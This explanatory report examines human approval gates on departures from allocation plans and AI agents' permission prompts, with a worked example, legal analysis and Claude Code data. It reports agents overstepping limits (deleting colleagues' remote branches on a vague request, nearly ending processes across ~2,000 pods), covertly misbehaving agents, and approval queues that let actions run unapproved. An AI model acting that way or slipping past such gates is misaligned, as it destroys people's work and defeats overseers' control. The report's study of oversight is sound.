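# Human approval before departing from an AI resource-allocation plan: how the gates are built and whether they work

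## What an approval gate on departures is and what it depends on

An allocation plan sets out how a scarce resource will be divided among uses or people, often with a timetable. Hospitals plan the use of operating theatres, transplant systems rank patients for donated organs, and AI companies divide compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run their models. Planners can't foresee everything, so people and programs end up using the resource in other ways. A use that differs from the plan by more than a permitted margin, the tolerance, is a departure. An approval gate is a rule that a named human, the reviewer, must approve a departure before it takes effect.

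Administrators have long had to balance fixed rules against discretion. Fixed rules treat like cases alike and let people predict what they will get, while discretion lets an official respond to a case that the rule's drafters never imagined. A gate is appealing because it keeps the rule as the default but allows exceptions, though it takes a second person's time. Whether it is worth that time depends on how often exceptions do harm, how many of them anyone notices, and whether the second person can tell a bad one from a good one.

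### Who departs from whose plan

An algorithm may be what departs from a plan, or it may have produced the plan. In the first case, an AI agent (a program that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal) works within limits that people set, such as a quota of processor hours, and a permission prompt appears when it is about to exceed them. In the second, a person wants to depart from the algorithm's plan. For example, a child-welfare worker who disagrees with a risk score may need a supervisor's consent to override it, meaning to replace the algorithm's output in that one case. The algorithm can be as simple as a formula that adds up weighted answers on a form, which can divide a resource just as a machine-learning model can. A gate can also apply when an organisation has declared how it will divide its compute, say with a guaranteed minimum for safety research, and then wants to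 spend part of that minimum on a product launch.

The context of a case is the facts that a reviewer needs and that the plan or score may leave out. Who knows these facts differs between the arrangements. An agent that has read thousands of files may know details that the person answering its prompt does not, while the person knows what the quota was meant to protect. Executives know more about their own compute than any outsider does, and the reviewer may well be their subordinate, so independence is the harder problem there. A caseworker who disputes a score has met the family, but the supervisor usually has not.

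### The parts of a gate

Suppose a university computing centre gives climate modelling 60% of each week's processor hours and genomics 30%, and keeps 10% in reserve. Its approval gate depends on this baseline plan. The plan needs definite figures, because an instruction to give climate work priority would not make clear what counts as a departure. The centre also has to keep dated versions of the plan, or a manager who wants an exception will edit it instead of asking for approval.

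The gate also depends on its tolerance, which is how far an allocation can depart from the plan without approval. At two percentage points a week, genomics can take 32%. A tolerance of zero would send the reviewer too many trivial departures, and one of ten points would catch only the most extreme. The period matters as much as the size, because a tolerance that resets every Monday lets genomics take its extra two points every week of the year. A cumulative limit over the quarter would prevent this.

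Monitoring means the records and checks that reveal a departure to someone other than the party making it. The centre's scheduling software logs hours by account but doesn't record their purpose, so a genomics job run under a climate account looks like climate work. A gate that relies wholly on voluntary requests has no monitoring in this sense, so it covers only people who are willing to ask.

The request gives the reasons for the departure, and often most of the context the reviewer will get. A free-text box and a menu of six standard reasons produce very different evidence. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that when AI agents write software in a large organisation's codebase, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so the evidence the reviewer needs is missing unless the surrounding system has recorded it.

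The rule should name the person who decides on each request, because nobody is responsible for a request sent to a shared inbox. The reviewer needs enough knowledge of the work to doubt the stated reasons and enough standing to refuse a senior colleague. The gate also depends heavily on what happens when nobody answers. An overworked reviewer lets almost everything through if silence counts as approval, and blocks almost everything if it counts as refusal, which teaches staff to work around the gate. Passing unanswered requests to a deputy after a fixed time helps if the deputy is less busy.

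Enforcement is whatever makes a refusal take effect. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where the action remains possible even after a reviewer records a rejection, from an effective gate, where the decision controls an enforcement point and so changes what can happen next. At the computing centre, a refusal sent by email is only advisory, whereas an effective gate prevents the scheduler from starting the job. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "action control" for limits that apply when an AI system acts, as distinct from limits on the data it may read. Such a control is harder to build when a person departs from the plan, since ward staff, for example, can keep a patient another night whatever the software recommends.

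Finally, an approval gate depends on its record. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a full version called "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from source data through recommendation and decision to the action and its effect. For an approval gate, that chain needs to include refusals as well as approvals, and some note of what happened afterwards, because an organisation that records only approved departures cannot learn how many harmless ones it blocked. A good record also gives the organisation evidence for loosening the gate. In Jarmak's scheme, an agent's authority widens one step at a time within a single class of action. A clean history in one class does not count toward another, and a minimum set of approvals always remains compulsory.

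### Approval before or review after

An organisation could instead let departures take effect and review them later, which causes no delay. Prior approval delays every departure that reaches the reviewer, including the harmless majority, and an approval that arrives after the need has passed has the same effect as a refusal.

On the other hand, the less a later decision can undo, the stronger the case for asking first. A surgeon cannot take back a transplanted organ for the patient who was next in line. Processor hours spent on the wrong project are also gone, though the centre can repay the losing group from next month's supply. A roster changed on Monday can be changed back on Tuesday. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects that many people affected by automated decisions lack the knowledge or means to use a legal right to human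 review afterwards, and that a remedy can come too late to prevent the harm. The same problems apply to any after-the-fact review that begins only when someone who lost out complains.

Deterrence is harder to compare. Review after the event stops no departure directly, and it deters only those who expect to be detected and care about the consequences, such as a manager with a career. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is that its operators cut its permissions afterwards, which guards only against later departures. Prior approval also deters, but it can deter useful departures, because people with good reasons may decide that the form is not worth the trouble. Those abandoned departures leave no trace. A mixed rule could let urgent departures go ahead at once on condition that somebody examines them within a day.

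### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 departures a year, of which 50 are harmful. Monitoring sends 60% of departures, harmful and harmless alike, to a reviewer before they take effect. Reviewers refuse 70% of the harmful departures they see and 10% of the harmless ones.

Of the 50 harmful departures, 30 reach the reviewer, who refuses 21. Of the 950 harmless ones, 570 arrive and the reviewer blocks 57. The other 29 harmful departures go ahead, 20 because monitoring missed them and 9 because the reviewer approved them. The calculation is a simple product:

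harmful departures stopped = number harmful × share detected × share of those refused

Multiplying the same terms for harmless departures gives the number wrongly blocked. Because the terms are multiplied, a high value for one cannot make up for a value near zero for another. The gate stops 1.5 harmful departures in an average year if the reviewer refuses 5% of everything, and 1.75 with the original reviewer if monitoring detects only 5% of departures.

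| Version of the gate | Harmful stopped (of 50) | Harmless blocked (of 950) | Harmless blocked per harmful stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | 57 | 2.7 |
| Reviewer refuses 5% of everything | 1.5 | 28.5 | 19 |
| Monitoring detects 5% | 1.75 | 4.75 | 2.7 |
| Monitoring detects 60% overall, 20% of harmful | 7 | 59 | 8.4 |
| Monitoring detects 60% overall, 90% of harmful | 31.5 | 55.5 | 1.8 |
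| Half of requests unanswered, silence approves | 10.5 | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Half of requests unanswered, silence refuses | 25.5 | 313.5 | 12.3 |

A gate with an indiscriminate reviewer and a gate with weak monitoring stop about the same number of harmful departures, but they need different repairs. A reviewer who refuses 5% of departures, harmful or not, blocks 19 harmless ones for each harmful one. That is the same ratio as among all departures, so refusing at random would work as well. Better monitoring would only add more of these random refusals. The poorly monitored gate refuses few departures, but it selects them as accurately as the original gate did, so detecting more departures would restore its performance.

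The least believable assumption in the example so far is that harmful and harmless departures are equally visible. Someone who knows that a departure is harmful has a reason to hide it, describe it as routine, or split it into pieces small enough to fall within the tolerance. If monitoring still detects 600 of the 1,000 departures but only 10 of the 50 harmful ones, the gate stops 7 harmful departures instead of 21. The overall detection rate is 60% in both cases, so an organisation that tracked only that rate would miss the difference. If harm instead comes mainly from large, conspicuous departures, and 45 of the 50 harmful ones reach the reviewer, the gate stops 31.5.

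Whether a gate is worth having depends on how much damage each kind of error does, as well as on these figures. Leaving aside delay and the reviewer's time, the original version is worthwhile when an average harmful departure does more than 2.7 times the damage of wrongly blocking a harmless one. The ratio seems likely to exceed that easily when organs or children's safety are at stake, but it may not when the plan allocates an afternoon's processor time.

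### Two senses of useless monitoring

In the original version of the example, monitoring detected harmful and harmless departures at the same rate, so detection alone did not indicate harm. Monitoring was still useful because the reviewer could use reasons and context to tell the two apart. Monitoring is useless in the strict sense when everything it shows the reviewer looks the same for harmful and harmless departures and the reviewer has no other source of information, so even a conscientious reviewer can only guess.

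People also call monitoring useless when they merely believe that it does not separate harmful departures from harmless ones, and that belief leads them to stop maintaining or heeding it. The belief can be reasonable even when it is wrong. The original gate issued 78 refusals, of which 57, or 73%, blocked harmless departures. Staff encounter those mistakes all year but never see the harm that the other refusals prevented. A gate that stops two-fifths of harmful departures can therefore get a reputation for being wrong about three times in four, which is accurate if only its refusals are counted.

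Staff can then make the belief true by how they act. They paste a stock phrase into the box for reasons. Nobody updates the baseline plan, so the software flags ordinary work and misses real departures. The requests all read alike, and the reviewer approves them out of habit. Suppose detection falls from 60% to 30% and the refusal rate for harmful departures falls from 70% to 35%, while the reviewer still refuses 10% of the harmless ones. The gate now stops about 5 harmful departures a year, and the share of its refusals that involve harmful departures drops from 27% to 16%. An evaluation at that point would support the staff's opinion much more strongly than the evidence did when they formed it.

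The two conditions call for opposite responses, so it helps to know which one is present. An organisation can investigate a random sample of departures, flagged or not, and compare how the gate treated the harmful and harmless ones. If it finds no difference, one unit can keep full records for a trial period and repeat the comparison. A difference in the second comparison suggests neglect, while no difference means the monitoring itself needs replacing.

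*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the early part of this slide. In its workshops, people trained in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, which leaves under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear account of their role and a way to contribute something meaningful. The workshops collected experiences and design ideas, but were not designed to measure whether frustrated checkers miss more errors.

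### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The 70% refusal rate in the example rests on the assumption that a reviewer can recognise most harmful departures. Green (*Computer Law & Security Review*, 2022) doubts that people can do this kind of work reliably. He collected 41 policy documents that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about controversial risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. He grouped them by their central principle. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". The counts describe his collection better than they describe the world's policies, because he sought out the controversial tools and all ten of their documents fall in the discretion group.

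In his main argument, Green compares these principles with research on how people use algorithms. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages an agency to add a person who rubber-stamps the output. Relying on human discretion assumes that people know when to overrule an algorithm, but most of the evidence he cites suggests they don't. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. No document in the collection defines "meaningful" input, and explaining the algorithm's output, a common remedy, can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

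Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and so scrutinise less. It causes errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows the system's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. Training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. At an approval gate, a reviewer with this bias is likely to grant an AI agent's request but refuse one from a caseworker who wants to set aside a computed score.

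Green also argues that if oversight does not work, a policy requiring it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and shifts blame to frontline staff. When Detroit police arrested a man on a mistaken facial recognition match, the system's vendors and the police chief all blamed the investigators. An approval gate could make it even easier to blame staff, because someone will have signed off on every departure that went wrong.

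His alternative is institutional oversight, in two stages. In the first, an agency must give a written justification for using an algorithm at all, given how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much individual judgement the decision needs. The agency must also show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee the tool as proposed, and it must plan to monitor them after adoption. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval.

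Green's argument applies to some approval gates on departures more than others. It concerns human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, which is much more like answering an agent's permission prompt than like a board reviewing how a company divides its compute. Green does not want human oversight simply removed, and he lists a rule requiring written reasons and supervisor approval for overrides among the mechanisms that deserve evaluation. Institutional oversight could not replace such a rule, because a council's approval of a scheduling tool in March does not settle whether a particular departure should go ahead one night in October.

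Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the criticism seriously but consider the literature mixed. They cite cases in which operators caught the errors of automated systems, and research on designs that help. In one design, the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, it is accepted automatically. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On some tasks, people decided more accurately when their choice was restricted this way. This result is evidence against the claim that oversight always fails, but it comes from classification tasks with a correct answer, and many decisions to depart from an allocation plan have no correct answer.

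### What effective review requires

Sterz and colleagues propose that an effective overseer needs four things: the causal power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Most parts of a gate support at least one of these. Enforcement gives the overseer causal power, while an advisory review that cannot stop anything offers only what they call a "pseudo-option". Monitoring and written reasons provide knowledge. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, so they count a job too dull for a normal person to concentrate on as a failure of oversight, not a personal lapse. Staff lose fitting intentions when they decide that monitoring is pointless. Sterz and colleagues derive the conditions from conceptual argument and set no threshold for how much knowledge or attention is enough.

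European law overlaps with this list. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its provision on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in its current wording, requires that people can oversee such systems effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
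- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

This is a power to intervene, and in general nobody has to approve the system's output before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. That is a full approval gate, although EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article also leaves open whether an employer may require a supervisor's consent before the overseer overrides an output. Such a requirement would put a condition on the power the article is meant to secure.

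Legal scholars doubt that anyone can enforce the less concrete items. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI systems and so neglects design and working context as causes of the bias. It also argues that the duty to enable awareness of the bias will be difficult to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that clear standards for "effective" oversight are still hard to define. It is much easier for an inspector to check that a stop button works than to establish whether the person beside it understands the system well enough to press it at the right time.

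Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, and notes that the new dates hold even if the standards are not ready. Some allocation plans will fall under the earlier date because Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks to workers, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended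 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

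## AI agents that must ask before exceeding approved limits

Universities and laboratories share supercomputers by giving each project an allowance of computing time. To run a job, a researcher tells the scheduler how many processors, how much memory and how much time it needs. People tend to request more than they need, because a job that runs out of memory or time fails, possibly after a long wait. An AI agent can make these requests much faster than a person can, so somebody has to decide which requests need checking and who will check them.

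### Fixed rules around an AI's estimate

*Diamond Agent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets one AI agent run jobs on several supercomputers. A language model reads a task description and drafts a "resource envelope", which gives a range for each resource. The lower end is the least the job needs to run correctly, and the upper end is the most that would still speed it up usefully. The envelope covers processors, memory, number of machines and running time, as well as requirements such as the type of chip. A researcher can also write one by hand.

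Conventional software then tests every queue on every supercomputer against nine categories of rule. These include whether the researcher may use that machine, whether it has the right chips and enough memory, and whether the job fits the site's time limit. The software also predicts what the job will cost. It keeps a placement only if both conditions hold:

every rule gives a pass, and predicted charge ≤ the amount the user lets this task spend at that site

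A job at one site cannot use spare credit from another. The software starts with the upper end of the range and cuts the request to what the site has available, but never below the lower end. It then picks the placement with the earliest estimated finish. The language model attaches a confidence value and its reasons to the envelope, but neither affects the rules.

Xie and colleagues tested three envelopes that the model had drafted, without editing them. They ran each job at the size the software selected and at other sizes for comparison. Most of the times below are averages of three runs, and those for 128 CPUs and two GPUs are averages of two. (CPUs are general-purpose processors, and GPUs are the chips that do most of the work in AI.)

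| Workload | Range in the AI's envelope | Size selected | Submission to finish | Other sizes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | 4–64 CPUs | 64 CPUs | 42 s | 4 CPUs: 226 s; 128 CPUs: 2,029 s |
| Running a model on one GPU | 2–16 CPUs | 16 CPUs | 146 s | 2 CPUs: 148 s |
| Training a model | 1–4 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 345 s | 1 GPU: 58 s; 2 GPUs: 55 s |

The model's estimate was too cautious for data preparation. It set the upper limit at 64 CPUs, but the work ran faster on 128, taking about 17 seconds once it started. However, the 128-CPU job queued for 2,012 seconds, so the lower limit gave the earliest finish because of the queue, not because of how well the work scales. For the second workload, the limit was too high, since 14 extra CPUs saved two seconds. The training estimate was right about speed, as each doubling of GPUs nearly halved the running time. But the wait for four GPUs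 meant the job took about six times as long to finish as it would have with one or two.

The model's stated confidence in the three cases was 0.86, 0.88 and 0.86. Three cases are too few to judge whether these values are accurate, but a reviewer could not have used the values to identify the request that needed changing. The experiment also did not test the model's time estimates, because every job requested the same 30 minutes.

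The fixed rules did better on a request that no site could meet. When the researchers asked for at least 200 GB of memory per accelerator, the software rejected the job at every site and recorded a reason for each rejection.

Diamond Agent does not need human approval to depart from a plan. Within preset bounds, its software may retry a failed job, extend the job's time limit or move it to another queue. In one trial, the plan was to spread four tasks across four supercomputers. Three tasks finished while the fourth was still queueing, so the software dropped the preference for separate machines and moved the fourth task to one that had already been used. All four finished within about 32 minutes without anyone intervening. Waiting for a person to approve the move could easily have taken longer than the job.

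This works because the software can check the limits exactly. It cannot check what the job is for, and the researcher's code runs with all of the researcher's own permissions. Xie and colleagues also leave limits on a workflow's total use to future work, so an agent could make a long series of acceptable requests that adds up to more than anyone intended.

### Arizona's rule of individual approval

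The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bars autonomous AI workflows from the university's supercomputers. It defines these as workflows in which an agent acts repeatedly, without a person approving each action, until it reaches a goal or threshold. Examples include an agent that submits new jobs based on earlier results, or changes a resource request and tries again. An agent that used Diamond Agent to run one experiment, read the result and start another would break this policy unless a person approved each step.

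Arizona does not count safeguards that exist only in a prompt or an agent's instructions as human oversight. Such safeguards depend on the same model whose behaviour is in doubt. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) similarly propose writing an application's permitted behaviour into a specification that separate software enforces, with checkpoints where work pauses for human permission. The limits then do not depend on the agent's self-restraint. Diamond Agent would meet this standard for resource requests but would still fail Arizona's requirement for individual approval.

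Arizona's gate is weaker when an agent acts than the ban suggests. The researcher who runs the agent is also the reviewer, and the policy describes no way for the computing centre to verify that an approval took place. The centre can watch for activity that looks autonomous and terminate it, even before staff know what the researcher intended. Staff contact the researcher afterwards when practical. A useful series of experiments and a runaway loop may look much the same to this monitoring. The university accepts that staff will sometimes terminate harmless work, but it doesn't say how often this happens. That is a reasonable choice when one faulty agent can slow down a machine that hundreds of people share.

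Individual approval also takes a lot of human attention. An agent that tries 200 settings for a model, choosing each one based on the last result, needs 200 approvals. Developers of coding agents have published data on how people handle this many requests.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's behalf. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that an approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval, such as before acting outside the sandbox. The user can approve that action alone or every action of the same type for the rest of the session.

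Users almost always approve Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Neither post explains how the company counted approvals, so the difference may not be a real increase.

Many users turn off the approval prompts as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with hundreds of sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them seem to have replaced prior approval with watching the agent and stepping in. Anthropic interprets the change as a gradual build-up of trust. But manual approval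 was also the default, according to the study's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Some people may simply have taken a while to set the product up the way they wanted.

Other users keep the prompts but write standing permissions, so the agent has little left to ask about. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands in advance. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command that began with the name of a common programming language. OpenAI attributes careless approvals to a lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both.

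Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. It happens partly because checking takes effort and often seems unnecessary. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when checking was easier or mistakes had worse consequences. Reading a command, working out what it affects and looking up an unfamiliar option may take a minute, while clicking "approve" takes a second. If the last hundred commands were harmless, even a conscientious programmer has a reason to approve the next one without checking it.

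### What an approval rate leaves out

Even so, a high approval rate does not show that people approve without looking, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A careful reviewer who refuses 90 of the harmful requests and 210 of the harmless ones approves 97% overall. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random also approves 97%, but stops only about 3 of the harmful ones.

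Anthropic's "auto mode" is a real example of how a reviewer can be selective while approving almost everything. It replaces the human reviewer with a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether each risky-looking action may go ahead. In Anthropic's reported tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, but 83% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It approves a larger share of actions than the users it replaces, so approval rate alone would make it look more careless than those users.

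The approval rate also covers only requests that reach a person. If a user has allowed most commands in advance, those commands don't trigger a prompt and aren't counted. Jarmak points out a similar problem with approvals that involve a correction. If a reviewer fixes the date range in every database query before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, even though the agent got the date range wrong every time. She recommends counting unmodified approvals separately and keeping rejected and timed-out requests in the record.

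Planting bad requests among good ones is a more direct test. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

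The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. If the testers refused harmless prompts at about that rate, they had some ability to pick out dangerous commands at first and almost none after 50 prompts. By then they would have resembled the reviewer in the earlier worked example who refuses 5% of everything. This can't be confirmed because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts.

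There are two reasons to expect somewhat better results from real users. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study in a post announcing that it would make auto mode the default. Still, real users would have to do far better than the testers' 13.6% to have a good detection rate. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should, if anything, have made them more careful.

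Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands in this test, only 6 more than the 937 the classifier blocked alone. Testers approved 800 of the commands that the classifier blocked. People might add more if they saw only the doubtful cases. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which sending selected cases to a person raised the detection rate by about 15% over blanket human oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The agents in that experiment misbehaved covertly, so the gain may differ for ordinary coding work.

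Another approach is to make people think when they are asked for approval. Jarmak describes an experiment with 199 participants in which such interventions reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers. One had people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Participants most disliked the versions that worked best. A company that chose its prompts by user satisfaction would therefore tend to drop the most effective ones, but if it ignored satisfaction, more people would turn the prompts off.

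Decision times can add to the evidence, but they are easy to misread. An expert can read a familiar one-line command in two seconds, but not a thousand-line change. Jarmak treats a short decision time as a reason to look closer and warns that speed is not the same as negligence. It also helps to know whether the reviewer opened the relevant files or test results before deciding. Neither Anthropic post gives decision times.

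Later reversals are evidence of how approved actions turned out. If people approve more requests without changes while the team has to undo more of the resulting work, the approvals have probably become less careful. A failure that appears weeks later has to be recorded against the original approval, or that approval will be counted as a success. This evidence comes slowly, and it misses damage that nobody notices or that can't be undone.

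Anthropic has some evidence about outcomes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used an AI model to grade how much harm each session contained. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the result of the planted-command test, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in Claude Code as a whole.

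On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally looks for another approach or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This is a sensible use of limited attention if the test results hold up in ordinary work, but it means a human reviewer sees few of the actions that the classifier wrongly allows.

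### An approval queue that could be bypassed

Even an attentive reviewer can't stop an action that runs without waiting for approval. Jarmak built an approval queue for her own software agents, which could prepare certain actions but were supposed to wait for a person before carrying them out. She then audited whether the queue controlled which actions ran.

Her method is to follow an action from the request to the lasting change it makes. In a contained environment, the tester removes each component the gate depends on. The tester also rejects, edits and cancels actions, lets requests time out, and presents stale approvals. A rejected action must fail by every available route. If someone edits an action in a way that changes its effect, it must go back to the reviewer.

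The queue failed the audit. Some scripts carried on without a person's approval when a required component was missing. Commands could also run without the validation the gate was meant to enforce, so what ran might not match what the reviewer had seen. The system could still report that an approval step existed. Jarmak found the same weakness in another of her systems. A check was supposed to stop an agent from changing code until it had reproduced the fault, but the check stopped working when one program was missing.

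Jarmak gives no count of the actions that got through, and two systems built by one person can't show how common the problem is. But they show that it can happen to a careful designer who wanted a strict gate. To account for such a fault, the product in the worked example must also be multiplied by the share of refusals that take effect.

For her audit method, Jarmak turned the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose for effective oversight into questions about a working gate:

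| Condition | Question | Evidence to collect | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can the reviewer stop or change this exact action? | What happens after a rejection, edit, cancellation or timeout | The click records agreement but controls nothing |
| Knowledge | Can the reviewer examine the inputs, target and consequences beforehand? | Missing context and logs that the reviewer can't open | The reviewer decides on incomplete information |
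| Self-control | Can the reviewer decide without a forced default or an impossible workload? | Default approvals, time pressure and use of overrides | The reviewer gives in instead of judging |
| Fitting intentions | Does the reviewer expect to check for this risk, and is he or she prepared to? | The reviewer's actions, escalations and interview answers | The role is ceremonial or covers some other risk |

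Permission prompts in coding agents do well on the first row if refusing a command reliably prevents it from running. The planted-command test suggests they do badly on the third row. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) gives a related warning that a button for taking over from an agent does not prove that anyone has effective control.

Jarmak also distinguishes gates that block an action until a condition is met, such as a valid signature, from gates where a person looks at evidence and decides. She considers an instruction in an agent's memory to be neither, because nothing independent of the agent enforces it. Arizona's policy on prompts follows the same reasoning.

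### Approving a plan or a single action

A person can approve an agent's plan as a whole or its actions one by one. Suppose an agent proposes to tune a climate model by running 200 jobs of two GPU-hours each. Someone reviewing the plan sees the aim, the method and the total of 400 GPU-hours, and can ask whether the likely improvement justifies that much computing. But the exact commands may not exist yet, and the plan may not cover what the agent will do if a job fails.

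Someone who reviews actions one at a time sees the exact command and its target, and may notice that it would overwrite another group's files. But each request is for only two GPU-hours, and the 150th doesn't show that the agent has already used 298 or that the results stopped improving after the 60th job. The reviewer would need to see a running total and a progress summary with each request.

Users seem to engage with plans more than with single actions. Anthropic found that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap may be because rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for a different one, and users lose little by doing so before work has begun. The figures show that people read plans and have opinions about them, but learning whether they notice dangerous ones would take another planted-request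 test.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that each action should be authorised separately, because broad trust granted at the start does not establish permission for a particular act. From their review of 89 sources, they also identify limiting the combined effect of separately permitted actions as a major unsolved problem. Their argument does not imply that a person should be asked to approve every action, since it concerns authorisation in general and software can make many of the decisions.

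The two kinds of approval can work together if the plan contains definite limits. A person could approve the climate experiment with a ceiling of 400 GPU-hours, a list of folders that the agent may change, and a tolerance of 10%. Software would check each action against those limits, and the agent would have to ask again before exceeding them. The reviewer would then get a few requests that matter instead of 200 nearly identical ones. This design fits Jarmak's recommendation to place human checks where intervention can still change the outcome. If an agent tends to widen its scope early on, a review of the finished product comes too late to save the compute.

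### Deleted branches at Anthropic

An agent lacks limits of this kind when a person gives it a vague instruction. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal log of incidents involving its agents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository. A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software, and colleagues may rely on one that is stored remotely. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those whose names fitted a pattern and deleted them.

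Anthropic says the agent misinterpreted the instruction and was "overeager", its term for an agent that pursues the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user intended. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Under the rules Anthropic later wrote for auto mode, a destructive and irreversible deletion like this needs clearer consent than such a vague request. The company does not say which permission settings were in force, whether a prompt appeared, or how much work anyone lost. The incident shows that an agent acted without adequate consent, but without these details it is unclear whether a human reviewer failed to refuse the deletion or never had the chance.

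Overeagerness is only one possible explanation. The same post describes honest mistakes, in which an agent misjudges how far an action's effects will reach, as a separate category, and a misread instruction could belong there. The distinction matters less for the gate than for training the model, because in either case the agent should have stopped and asked.

Anthropic says auto mode would now block this deletion, but its classifier has trouble with similar cases. It missed about 9 of the 52 overeager actions (17%) in the company's test set. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not clearly authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A human reviewer who had not followed the conversation would face the same difficulty.

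An agent can do more damage when it has access to a company's computing cluster. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped one of its internal agents from ending processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs). The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic doesn't say what the agent had been asked to do. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

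## Dividing an AI company's compute between customers, safety and research

A permission prompt can keep one agent within its limits on a computing cluster, but executives decide how to divide the cluster. An AI company uses some of its compute to run finished models for customers (inference) and some for capabilities research, meaning the training runs and experiments that produce more powerful models. Another part goes to safety research, which includes alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

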